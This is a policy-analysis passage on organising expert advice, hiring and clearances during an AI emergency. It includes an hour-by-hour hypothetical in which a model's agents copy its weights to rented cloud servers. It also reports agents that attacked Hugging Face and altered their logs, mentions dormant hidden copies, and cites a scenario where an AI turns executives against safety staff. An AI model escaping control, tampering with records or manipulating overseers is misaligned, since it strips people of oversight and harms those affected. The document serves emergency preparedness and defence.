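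Secrets are also easier to keep among fewer people. If each person who learns a secret has a 5 per cent chance of letting it out, telling ten people creates a 40 per cent chance of a leak. In an AI emergency, an attacker could learn from a leak what the government knows, or the public could learn how to get round a model's safeguards. Advisers can also say things in private that they would not say in front of rivals. An official might admit to one trusted person that a favourite programme has failed, but not to a committee that controls its budget.

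A single adviser is also clearly responsible for the advice. When a group gets something wrong, each member can say that everyone else agreed. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes research on "social loafing", in which people make less effort in a group because they won't be held individually responsible if it fails. An adviser whose name is on the recommendation has a stronger reason to check the figures. Over several decisions, the leader also learns how far to trust that person, which is harder with a committee whose members keep changing.

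The strongest argument for relying on one expert may be that very few people understand a rare problem deeply, and adding others can dilute their advice. If an adviser who is right nine times in ten votes with four colleagues who are right six times in ten, the majority is right only about 79 per cent of the time, less often than the best adviser alone. The same applies to estimates. Averaging one expert whose typical error is 5 with another whose typical error is 10 gives a typical error of about 5.6 even if their mistakes are independent, which is worse than using the first expert's estimate alone.

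Experiments on pairs of people match this arithmetic. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports that two people of similar ability did better together than apart on a test of perception, while pairs of very unequal ability did worse than their better member. The unequal pairs seem to have weighted their two opinions too equally. Something similar nearly happened with the Macondo well, where the whole science team had agreed to reopen it before the one specialist in underground flow produced his model.

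The case for relying on one expert depends on picking the right person. The arithmetic holds only if the leader can identify an expert who is right nine times in ten, and leaders usually know only who has a good reputation. Even the right person may advise outside their field, as Lindemann did on German morale. And knowing who was responsible for a mistake is of limited value if it cannot be undone.

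### Which arrangement suits which decision

The choice between one expert and several depends mainly on how different the available experts are, how easily someone else can check the advice, and how serious a mistake would be.

| Arrangement | Does better when | Does worse when |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted adviser | Hours matter, secrecy is essential, or the leader can reverse the decision cheaply | The adviser has a stake in the answer, or nobody else sees the advice |
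| One specialist on a rare problem | The specialist knows far more than anyone else and others can test the result | The leader is relying on reputation, or the question moves outside the specialist's field |
| Separate estimates, then an average | The question has a numerical answer, and the experts have similar ability but different data and employers | They all rely on the same source |
| Estimates weighted by test results | Someone has scored the experts beforehand on similar questions | The technology has changed since the test |
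| Group discussion | Different members hold different pieces of the answer and a chair draws them out | A senior person states a preference first |
| Multiple advocacy | The facts are mostly clear, the options are not, and there are days to decide | One side has most of the evidence or most of the skill |

The case for relying on one adviser is weakest when the decision is hard to reverse, such as releasing secret technical details to the public, because waiting overnight for a second opinion usually does less harm than the possible mistake. One adviser is easiest to justify for first steps that give the government more time, such as cutting a system off from the internet for a few hours, since it can correct them once more people have looked at the evidence.

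A leader who can make only one extra call should choose someone with a different employer and different evidence from the first adviser. If the correlation between advisers' errors is 0.3, a second adviser cuts the typical error from 10 to 8.1, while going from five advisers to ten cuts it only from 6.6 to 6.1. Both advisers should give their answers before they hear each other's.

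## How quickly can outside experts be brought into government?

US agencies usually take three to six months to hire an outside expert, and clearing that person to see the most secret intelligence can take more than a year. An official can phone the same expert within the hour, but normally can't share classified evidence on the call. A reserve of AI experts could provide surge capacity, the ability to bring many qualified outsiders into government quickly during a crisis. By late 2026 the United States had ordered work on such a reserve, but there was no public sign that it was operating. Britain has less need for a reserve because it employs many AI specialists permanently.

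*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the American rules. Three research groups wrote it, including the Institute for Law & AI, which specialises in the legal side.

### Which experts a government might need

The report divides AI security experts into eight types. The right-hand column shows how each type applies to a case where a model has copied itself onto rented computers.

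| Type of expert | Possible job after a model escapes |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why the model did it |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Test what else it can do |
| Multi-agent safety | Predict how the copies might work together |
| Engineering and hardware | Spot unusual computer use and shut copies down |
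| Adversarial defence | Protect the model's weights and look for hidden triggers |
| Application-layer security | Stop people from misusing it through connected software |
| Data integrity and forensics | Check whether someone tampered with its data or records |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Compare the developer's controls with official standards |

An agency that asks for "an AI expert" could easily get someone with the wrong expertise. The kind of expert it needs also affects how it can hire, since some model testers work for non-profits such as METR, while application-layer specialists mostly work for companies.

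### From the first call to the first classified briefing

Suppose an agency dealing with the escaped model wants a researcher who tests models at a rival AI company. She is a US citizen and has never had a security clearance. Much of her pay is in unvested shares, which she will own only if she stays at the company for another two years.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Find her and phone her | Hours if an official knows her, otherwise days |
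| Get her employer's agreement | Days, if it agrees |
| Choose a hiring route, define the job, check her finances and appoint her | Three to six months |
| Clear her for Secret material | Several months |
| Clear her for Top Secret material and the most restricted intelligence | Six months to more than a year |
| Brief her in a secure room | Hours |

The times for hiring and clearance come from the Institute for Law & AI, and the other times are rough estimates. If the agency hired the expert first and then started the highest clearance, she would wait at least nine months and perhaps more than 18. If it did both at once, clearance would usually take longer than hiring, so faster hiring alone would not get her into the briefing sooner.

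An outside expert could help much sooner with evidence that is not secret. Steven Chu gathered his oil-spill scientists in two days, and SAGE could invite academics to meetings without making them civil servants. An AI emergency may involve both intelligence reports and a company's confidential records, and the company may object to a competitor's employee reading its logs.

### The three hiring routes

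The Institute for Law & AI looked for routes into the federal government that avoid the usual competition for jobs and let people work only when needed. It considered three the most useful.

| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Expert or consultant appointment | Schedule A appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, non-profit groups and federally funded research centres, after 90 days in their job | Anyone with the right expertise, including company staff | Depends on the category, but most accept company staff |
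| Work allowed | Most work, including leading projects, but not supervising federal staff | Leading projects and giving advice, but not regular employees' work or covering staff shortages | Depends on the category, and can include regular employees' work |
| Who pays | The agency, the lending organisation or both | The agency, unless the expert waives the pay | The agency |
| Time limit | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | None for occasional work | 60 days a year for a "critical hiring need", longer in other categories |
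| Hiring time | Three to six months, sometimes a year | No reliable average | Usually weeks or months |

The institute says even these quicker routes routinely take three to six months. That figure comes mainly from guidance on ordinary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so it may overstate how long a single urgent appointment would take.

The researcher can't use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act because she works for a company. The Act excludes even public benefit corporations, which are companies with a stated social purpose. A METR employee could qualify, but if METR had not lent anyone before, the agency would first have to certify METR and negotiate an agreement.

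The agency could appoint her as an expert. She could waive her government pay and keep receiving her company salary. This matters because top AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, while base pay for such a post was capped at about $163,000 in 2025. But if the agency already employs people to test models, its lawyers might decide that she would be doing those employees' work. They could then narrow the job or refuse the appointment.

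Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, probably suits her best. Its "critical hiring need" category lets an agency hire someone for 30 days, and the institute thinks an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. The agency can extend the job once, by another 30 days, if the extension is essential to its work. Even 60 days may not be enough, given that the Deepwater Horizon well leaked for 87 days.

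### What Tech Force shows about hiring speed

The US government has tried to hire technologists faster. In December 2025 it launched Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year jobs. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, expected to start making offers within 30 to 45 days, according to Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*.

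The first Tech Force recruit started work in May 2026, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported about 500 recruits by mid-November, half the original goal.

The main problem came after candidates had been found. The personnel office had given agencies a list of more than 700 vetted people, but Kupor said it took time to get from an agency's decision to a formal offer (FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). In May the office had hired about 200 people, and only ten had started. An Energy Department official used AI to write a job description faster, but still had to wait for a certified specialist to approve it (FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*).

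The Tech Force delays show that vetting people in advance saves little time if the agency still has to do the rest of the paperwork. They don't show how fast an agency would move in an emergency, because Tech Force fills ordinary two-year jobs.

### Clearances and citizenship

Outside researchers can't apply for a security clearance themselves. An agency has to sponsor them, and investigators then look into their background, including finances, foreign contacts and past drug use. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the rules on drug use may disqualify or discourage useful people, especially in Silicon Valley.

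An expert who is not a US citizen generally cannot get a US security clearance. Agencies can give foreign specialists limited access to particular secrets, but this exception is narrow. Non-citizens earned 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022, so the rule excludes many of the people best able to help. It is meant to reduce the risk that a hostile state could put pressure on an expert whose family lives there.

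### Shares, later work and the employer

The main conflict-of-interest law applies to the researcher even if she serves for only a few days. It covers her own shares and her employer's financial interests. If the government shut down the rival's model, her company might gain customers, so she could need a waiver before working on the case.

Selling her shares would not solve this while she kept her job, and she normally can't sell shares that have not vested. Her company could let them vest early. For most federal employees, early vesting could break a ban on outside pay for government work, but special government employees (David Sacks was one) are exempt. But they can't claim the tax deferral that other federal employees can when they sell assets to avoid a conflict, so an early sale could bring her a large tax bill.

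She may also find it harder to get a waiver than a rich investor would, because her shares may be most of what she owns.

The legal limits on her later work are fairly narrow. After she leaves, she can never represent anyone before the government on a specific case she worked on substantially, if the government is a party or has a strong interest in it. She could still return to her company and test models. But cautious employers may restrict her more than the law requires. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology tells its staff that if they work substantially on a matter for the government, they cannot work on the same matter when they return.

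Getting an expert's employer to release her may be the hardest step. If one company's model escapes, the others will want their best testers to check whether their own models could do the same. Academics can also struggle to get leave for government service, even in normal times, one expert told the institute. An organisation that lends someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can end the assignment at any time.

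### Testing the proposed remedies

The most ambitious proposal from O'Brien and colleagues is a national AI reserve corps. The government would clear members in advance, train them together and call them up as special government employees, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. Congress has already given similar job protection to civilian reservists who help with natural disasters. If the researcher had joined a year or more earlier, officials could brief her as soon as she reached a secure room. The reserve could not remove her conflict of interest in advance, because nobody knows which company's model will cause the emergency.

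Retainer contracts would be easier to set up. An agency would agree duties and prices beforehand, then call on the contractor when needed. Even without such a contract, the agency can skip full competition in cases of "unusual and compelling urgency". Contracting would work well for research centres such as RAND and MITRE, which already have cleared staff. The researcher would still need a clearance. Many of the ethics rules for federal employees would not apply to her as a contractor, which would save time but remove a safeguard that her case particularly needs.

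An interim clearance lets someone start after preliminary checks, while the full background investigation continues. It could save the researcher months if the briefing contained only ordinary secrets, but it usually would not give her access to the most restricted intelligence. A faster legal exception, in a 2009 executive order, lets an agency head share classified information with an uncleared person when an imminent threat to life or the defence of the country requires it. The agency must reveal as little as possible, so the exception suits one urgent question better than weeks of work.

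A new hiring authority could remove the rules that make the three existing routes awkward. Congress could create one, or the personnel office could add an AI category to Schedule A without a new law. Either change would make it easier to appoint the researcher, but would not solve the problems with her clearance, shares or employer.

An inventory of existing staff might make it unnecessary to call in an outside expert. A 2023 GAO study found that the Pentagon had trouble identifying its own AI workforce. If officials had a list of each person's skills and clearances, they might find a suitable engineer at a national laboratory the same day. This is the cheapest remedy, but it wouldn't bring outside experts in any faster or supply skills that the government lacks.

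Security clearance is usually the longest step, so the government would gain most by clearing people before an emergency. It could start with a few dozen people from different employers and find out how many would come when called.

### Objections to a reserve

Basic pay for a reserve would be fairly low. At the $163,000 salary, a working day costs about $630, so training 100 reservists for ten days a year would cost about $630,000 in pay, compared with $16.3 million to employ all 100 permanently. Clearances, exercises and secure rooms would add to the cost, but a reserve should still be much cheaper than permanent staff. The government would get correspondingly less work from it in normal times.

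A more serious objection is that reservists who expect to return to an AI company may avoid conclusions that would hurt it. Short appointments give people fewer opportunities to act on a conflict of interest, as the Institute for Law & AI argues, but in an emergency one piece of advice could be worth billions of dollars to an employer. A rule against reservists judging their own company would help, although they may also be lenient towards a rival they hope to join.

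Tech Force raises a similar concern. Its 37 partner companies, which include OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, nominate employees for temporary government service and help recruits find private-sector jobs afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. There is no evidence that this has distorted any advice.

A reserve should hold more current knowledge than a permanent staff cut off from the companies, because its members would keep working on new models. But a member who moved into management could still have a valid clearance after their skills had become outdated, so the government would need to check each year what members were working on and replace some of them.

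### What the US adopted in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. It gave Kupor's office 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, so the office could meet the deadline before the reserve existed. The memorandum does not specify the reserve's size, its budget or how its members would get clearances.

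Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the idea of the reserve in *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, but pointed out that it had no money from Congress and no law to protect it from a future president. The group wants Congress to create a reserve of experts who already have security clearances. The idea also has support on the political right. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, proposed a part-time Tech Force Reserve in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood.

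The memorandum also told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, but it did not create a new hiring authority. House drafts of the annual defence bill included trials of faster technical hiring. In June the Pentagon started War Force, a branch of Tech Force that aims to recruit hundreds of engineers (Jamison 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). These programmes could give agencies more people who understand AI, but few early-career recruits could replace the researcher.

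The government was also rebuilding an IT workforce it had just cut. Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left under the Trump administration by June, and new hiring had replaced only about 3,000 of them, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). Some of those who left may still have clearances, so it would make sense to look for the first reservists among them.

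### Britain's permanent staff

AISI already employs most of its technical specialists before an emergency starts. A minister who needs a model tested can ask someone who has already signed a contract, declared their interests and gone through security checks. In the escaped-model case, AISI's staff could start within hours if they had access to the model and the necessary clearances. They would also know one another, unlike the members of a newly assembled group.

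Britain pays for AISI's technical staff whether or not there is an emergency. AISI has offered them well above normal civil service pay, with advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, but frontier AI companies can pay far more. AISI's staff keep up with new models by testing them, though they may know less than company staff about how developers train them. If several of them left for an AI company at once, Britain would face the same slow recruitment as the United States.

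British clearances also take time. The usual clearance for secret material depends more on how long someone has lived in the country than on citizenship, which makes it easier to employ foreign researchers who have settled in Britain, but not recent arrivals.

AISI can't employ a specialist for every possible emergency. If an escaped model were interfering with a power grid, AISI would need engineers who know that grid, and perhaps someone from the model's developer. Britain still needs a way to bring in outsiders quickly, but they would join a team that already has the expertise to question their advice.

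## How should expert consultation in an AI emergency be organised?

A government should choose in advance who will run the response and which experts to call, and it should check the developer's account against records the developer does not control. The experts should first give their judgements separately and in writing, and anyone who disagrees should be able to reach the decision-maker directly. Several published proposals include parts of this arrangement, but most cover which offices to create in much more detail than how a leader should weigh experts' advice once an emergency has started.

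### What the published proposals recommend

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to work out how the US government would cope with an AI emergency. They worried about detection and response, but also about whether warnings would reach the right officials and be understood. A junior official might hear from a concerned engineer and not know whom to tell, or a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. They proposed a dedicated office for AI emergencies, a hotline with trained staff, and government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Under their plan, in the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control emergency, the government would halt development of the model, secure its weights, and call a meeting of AI and national security experts. They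 did not specify which experts, or what to do if the experts disagreed.

RAND published several papers on loss of control in 2025. According to Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, one stressed readiness and coordination among many organisations, another argued that planning was urgent and outlined how to begin, and a third analysed technical ways to stop a loss of control, such as shutting down the internet. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on AI security incidents the same year. Mengesha and colleagues think that RAND's plan and the Centre's work each cover one kind of threat in detail but leave out other kinds.

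Egan and colleagues propose making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. They also propose that a White House working group prepare playbooks listing the government's legal powers and whom to alert. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, with teams of experts from allied countries ready to help.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer from August 2026, proposed an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Its author says they led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, from 2021 to 2025, which suggests the author is Jen Easterly, its director for most of that time. Technical leaders from the AI companies would join intelligence and security officials to ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent events was. They would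 send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, start an emergency response or alert the president.

Gruetzemacher's framework separates accidents from AI systems that work against human control. In an accident, such as a group of AI agents using up a resource faster than people can react, automatic circuit breakers would stop the activity, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Against a hostile system, officials would escalate their response step by step. Experts would therefore do most of their work on accidents beforehand, when they set the circuit breakers, but officials would need their advice throughout the response to a hostile system. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, which a leader would ask about first.

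China's general emergency system has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests that a company facing an emergency might also call on outside experts vetted in advance.

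| Proposal | Experts consulted | Who convenes them | Trigger | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | AI and national security experts | A new emergency office | Agreed "red lines" | Staff interviews, auditors, a hotline and test results |
| Egan and colleagues | CAISI, AI companies and cloud companies | A White House group on policy, and CISA on cyber incidents | A definition of "AI incident" that agencies have yet to agree | Voluntary reports, with a plan for compulsory ones |
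| Wilkinson and colleagues | AI safety institutes and allied experts | National governments | Set conditions that activate powers automatically | Data that governments can demand quickly |
| AI risks council, in Oman Observer | Company technical leaders and security officials | The federal government | None, since it meets weekly | Incidents, near misses and foreign intelligence |
| Gruetzemacher | Not covered | National security officials, for a hostile system | Automatic for accidents, a decision for hostile systems | Not covered |
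| Chinese guidelines | Mainly the AI provider's own staff | The AI provider | Four levels of severity | Automated monitoring of what goes into and out of a model |

Members of the weekly council would already know one another and would presumably have their clearances, which is a large advantage over a group that meets only in a crisis. But the council has no seat for academics or independent testers, so almost everyone with technical knowledge would work for a company that might be under suspicion. A single accountable official would speed up decisions, but could also become the only route for warnings to the president. The chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up six weeks after the article appeared, could be that official.

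### What should start the consultation

A government can consult nobody until it learns that something is wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists the main reporting deadlines for AI companies elsewhere:

- California's law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
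- New York's law gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and takes effect in January 2027.
- The EU's code of practice gives them two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The European code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make company lawyers less inclined to delay a report.

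None of these deadlines suits an escaped model. A copy that has not yet hurt anyone may not count as an imminent risk to life, and it could spread widely within two days. Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Governments therefore need a second source of warnings. Cloud companies are well placed to provide one because they can see unusual activity on their own machines.

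The threshold for consulting experts should be low enough that consultation starts in time, but high enough that frequent false alarms don't lead experts to stop answering. A framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A government could use similar lines, with two duty officers holding a call when a yellow line is crossed and the experts convening when a red line is crossed. It should set these lines itself because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the companies' own thresholds differ and nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

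### Planning by capability

Rather than predict which emergency is most likely, Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a varied set of scenarios. The researchers chose four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI with biology, and AI with cyberattacks. Each class has three features with two possible values, such as intended or unintended, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations and roughly one scenario for each.
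2. List the government's possible capabilities as an action and a target, such as containing a model's deployment.
3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Three questions have yes-or-no answers: whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. Its effectiveness and its harmful side effects each get a score from 1 to 3. Raters write down their reasons before they give a score.
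4. Choose a rule for what counts as useful, and work out the share of scenarios in which each capability passes.

The first step guards against a list dominated by one type of scenario. Of the 15 scenarios that US emergency planners adopted in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the capabilities they prepared.

Suppose a government rates its ability to cut off a cloud company's customer in the escaped-model scenario. This ability is needed in the scenario, works very well (effectiveness 3) and does some harm to innocent customers (side effects 2). It passes the "no-regret" rule, which requires effectiveness of at least 2 and side effects of at most 2, and the "decisive" rule, which requires effectiveness of 3. It fails the "do-no-harm" rule, which allows side effects of at most 1. If it passes the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios, its score under that rule is 0.5.

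The pilot rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But under the decisive rule, getting institutions to work together scored only 0.04, while containing a model's deployment scored 0.32. Coordination seems to help in most emergencies but is seldom enough to end one. The researchers estimated the gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks.

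The research team gave these ratings itself, and a different team might well have given different ones. Covering all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 sets of ratings, before a second person checked any of them. But two of the recommendations are cheap and depend little on the ratings. Governments should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check that they can still reach their contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators.

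The method covers what a government must be able to do but includes little about who should advise it. A planner could add a column for the person who would know whether each capability was needed. For cutting off a cloud customer, that person might be an engineer at the cloud company, and the planner would record the engineer's name, deputy and telephone number.

### An escaped model, hour by hour

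The following sequence draws on these proposals and on past emergencies. No government is known to have adopted or tested it as a whole, and the figures are illustrative.

In a hypothetical emergency, an American AI company calls the government at six on a Tuesday morning. Overnight, a large amount of data left a machine that holds the weights of an unreleased model. Agents running on that model had access to the company's account with a cloud provider, and 40 servers were rented through the account that nobody at the company remembers ordering.

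**Hour 0 to 1.** A duty officer at the lead agency takes the call and alerts the official who will make the decisions. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing the lead agency beforehand, and the confusion in the Japanese prime minister's office after the Fukushima accident supports this advice. The officer asks the developer to stop all work with the model and secure the remaining weights, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. The officer also asks the cloud company to block the 40 servers' outside connections but leave the servers running, which limits further copying and preserves the evidence.

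One technical adviser is enough for these steps, because the government can undo them within minutes. But Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies elsewhere, and blocking the servers could alert those copies. Watching for an hour might reveal where the copies are, but would also give the model another hour to spread. Blocking the servers is probably the better choice, because only 40 are known and the government has no idea how many others there are.

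The officer also needs a lawyer. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a dangerous product, and in 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect one company's remote-access software. According to Egan and colleagues, such orders do not bind private companies in general, so the response in the first hour may depend on whether the cloud company agrees to help.

**From hour 1 to hour 3**, the officer's team puts the first questions to the people best placed to answer them and finds someone else to check each answer.

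| Question | Who can answer | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the weights leave the company? | The developer's security engineers | Compare their logs with the cloud company's record of incoming data |
| Where are copies running? | The cloud company | Ask other cloud companies and payment firms about linked accounts |
| Did the model do this, or did a person steal it? | The developer and the intelligence agencies | Have outside investigators examine staff logins and the agents' records |
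| What can the model do? | The people who tested it | Ask CAISI or AISI to repeat the most important tests on an isolated copy |
| What would a wider shutdown break? | The cloud company | Ask the hospitals, banks and others that use its servers |

Officials could easily overlook the question about theft. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a foreign state steals a model with an insider's help. The first signs of such a theft could look much like a model escaping. If a person took the weights, the government would need police officers and diplomats as well as engineers.

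**Between hours 3 and 4**, five experts with different employers write down their judgements before hearing one another's. Each gives the probability that a working copy is running outside the company, a range for the number of servers, and the evidence that would change their mind. They also declare any stake in the answer. They then share their evidence and answer again. This is a much shortened form of structured elicitation, and experts had far more time when that method was tested.

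| Expert | First probability | After sharing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's head of security | 20% | 65% |
| Cloud company engineer | 70% | 85% |
| CAISI tester | 60% | 80% |
| Engineer at a rival AI company | 55% | 75% |
| Intelligence analyst | 40% | 70% |
| Average | 49% | 75% |

In this example, the cloud engineer had seen an incoming transfer the same size as the weights, which nobody else knew about. The decision-maker should see both columns and the reason for the change. If the experts had come closer to agreeing without new evidence, they might have been following the most confident person.

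Whether the difference between 49 and 75 per cent matters depends on the decision. An action is worthwhile, on average, if the probability that a copy is loose is greater than the action's cost divided by the loss it would prevent in that case. Suppose the loss would be $100 million. Blocking the 40 servers costs perhaps $50,000, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05 per cent, and the experts' disagreement is irrelevant. Closing the whole data centre costs $60 million, which raises the threshold to 60 per cent, so it is worthwhile if the probability is 75 per cent but not if it is 49.

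This assumes that closing the data centre would certainly prevent the loss. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the threshold would be 60/(100 × 0.5), or 120 per cent, so closing it would not be worthwhile even if a copy were certainly there. The official should ask the experts whether the closure would work, as well as whether the model has escaped. The estimate of the loss will be the least reliable number in the calculation, so the official should repeat the calculation with several estimates.

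**Hour 4 to 6.** The team checks the developer's account more closely, because the developer may be honest and still wrong. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how Chinese hackers had got into its cloud systems, but Egan and colleagues note that it gave the wrong cause. A government review board didn't publish its own findings until the following April, which would be far too late in an emergency.

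A faster check starts with records outside the developer's control, such as the cloud company's billing and traffic data. These also deserve more weight than the developer's own logs, which the model may have been able to alter, as OpenAI's agents altered some of theirs. An independent tester should meanwhile get the agents' raw records instead of a summary. METR and Redwood Research needed six days at OpenAI's offices for their review, so two hours would be enough only for a narrow question, such as whether an agent used the cloud account.

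**Hour 6.** A neutral chair presents the options to the decision-maker, which is the main idea of multiple advocacy. Any expert who disagrees may write one page, which the chair must pass on unedited to everyone who received the main advice. Before a step that is hard to reverse, the dissenter also gets five minutes with the decision-maker in person. This rule would have sent Roy Woodruff's warnings about the X-ray laser to the officials who had heard from Edward Teller, although they might still not have believed him.

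The chair also writes down what would change the decision. For example, one new copy outside the 40 servers might lead to a wider shutdown, and a full explanation of the overnight transfer might end the emergency.

**Hours 6 to 48.** The group reviews its advice every six hours, as the US government did with its decision to keep the Macondo oil well shut. It also reviews the advice immediately if one of the agreed conditions occurs. The other AI companies search their own systems for similar activity, and AISI and other allied institutes ask cloud companies in their countries to do the same. Wilkinson and colleagues think the existing network of institutes is best suited to this kind of joint work, because its members already test models together.

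The most dangerous point in an AI emergency may be when responders are eager to stand down. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will have to start over. Since no one can prove that no copies of the AI system remain, a reasonable standard would be two searches by separate teams, with someone outside the developer deciding whether the searches were good enough.

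### Speed or breadth

If a model is copying itself every hour, there won't be time to convene a balanced panel. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide anything, which is a good argument for automatic circuit breakers. But a circuit breaker that trips by mistake also does damage. Cutting off a cloud region that hospitals use, for example, could hurt more people than the model would.

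More experts catch more mistakes, as Exxon and Shell showed when they caught some before the test of the Macondo well. The six-hour sequence therefore uses one adviser for steps that officials can undo and five for the rest. Its weakness is that officials may wrongly think a step is reversible. For example, servers that they shut down can come back online in minutes, but a patient who missed an operation because of the shutdown may not recover as easily.

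### Secrecy or outside checking

An attacker who learned which servers the government was watching could move the model to others. Companies also have trade secrets, and may tell officials less if they expect the information to be made public. Egan and colleagues report that during an investigation of Chinese hacking of telephone networks, companies became reluctant to share information with the government's review board, which could not compel them to do so.

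The argument for outside checking is that secrecy can hide mistakes as well as protect sources. If only the developer and the intelligence agencies see the evidence, nobody without a stake in the outcome can test it. Egan and colleagues propose a new review board with the power to demand information, along with legal protection for companies that cooperate. These measures would help more after an emergency than during one.

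An outside expert does not always need all the secret information. For example, an engineer judging whether a transfer contained the model's weights needs to know its size, time and destination, but not the name of the informant who reported it. The government could prepare such a limited briefing in minutes if it had agreed the format with companies beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues add that allies can share scenarios without sharing intelligence, so much of the preparation need not be secret.

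### One spokesperson or visible disagreement

A single spokesperson can give the public clear instructions and correct rumours. People who hear experts contradict one another on television may not know whether to leave their homes or turn off their computers. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare their public explanations before a crisis, partly to avoid panic and misplaced blame.

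However, a single message can hide a real dispute, as Harold Denton's statement to reporters did at Three Mile Island. If the dispute comes out later, people will have less reason to believe the next announcement. Outside experts who could settle it may also not know it exists.

The spokesperson could say that the experts disagree. "Most of our advisers think a copy is running, one does not, and we are keeping the servers blocked until we know" is clear enough for a press conference. The government could publish the written judgements afterwards, with the secrets removed. Some experts would write more cautiously if they expected publication, so the government should tell them before they start whether it plans to publish.

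### AI systems as advisers

An investigation may produce far more records than people can read in a day. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a language model could search that many in minutes. It could also translate foreign reports or draft a list of legal powers. Responders who refused all such help could lose hours they need. Gruetzemacher goes further and lists using another AI system against a rogue one among the mildest responses.

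Officials should not seek advice about an emergency from an AI model suspected of contributing to it. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, an AI system proposes ways to make its own container more secure. The ideas look good, but the scientists don't fully understand why they should work and cannot reliably test them. The company's executives come to trust the system because of its other discoveries, and then side with it against their own safety staff.

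Using a different company's model removes the most obvious problem but leaves others. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so two models may miss the same clue. The second company may also gain customers if its rival has to shut down. An escaped model with access to the government's network might also tamper with whatever system the government was using.

A government would be sensible to use AI systems only for work that a person can check quickly. An engineer can easily look at a suspicious log line that a model has found, but would have to redo the whole analysis to judge a model's recommendation to close a data centre. The government should choose the system before the emergency, test it on old incidents whose causes are known, and run it on a separate network. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models to rate government capabilities and concluded that such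 ratings need validation against expert judgement before anyone relies on them.

### What exercises have tested

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents, in June and September 2024, in which participants talked through an imaginary emergency. According to Egan and colleagues, the June exercise included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, with observers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA drew on both exercises for a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI cyber incidents.

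They therefore produced useful results, but mainly about sharing information. Egan and colleagues do not report how long it took to check a company's account, or whether any leader changed a decision after hearing dissent. Chatham House has run exercises that made participants think about the wider consequences of their choices, which is a separate skill.

A 2026 government assessment of Britain's general emergency planning covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, included a team that looked for weaknesses in the assessment itself. But Britain's risk register treats AI as a long-term problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require across departments.

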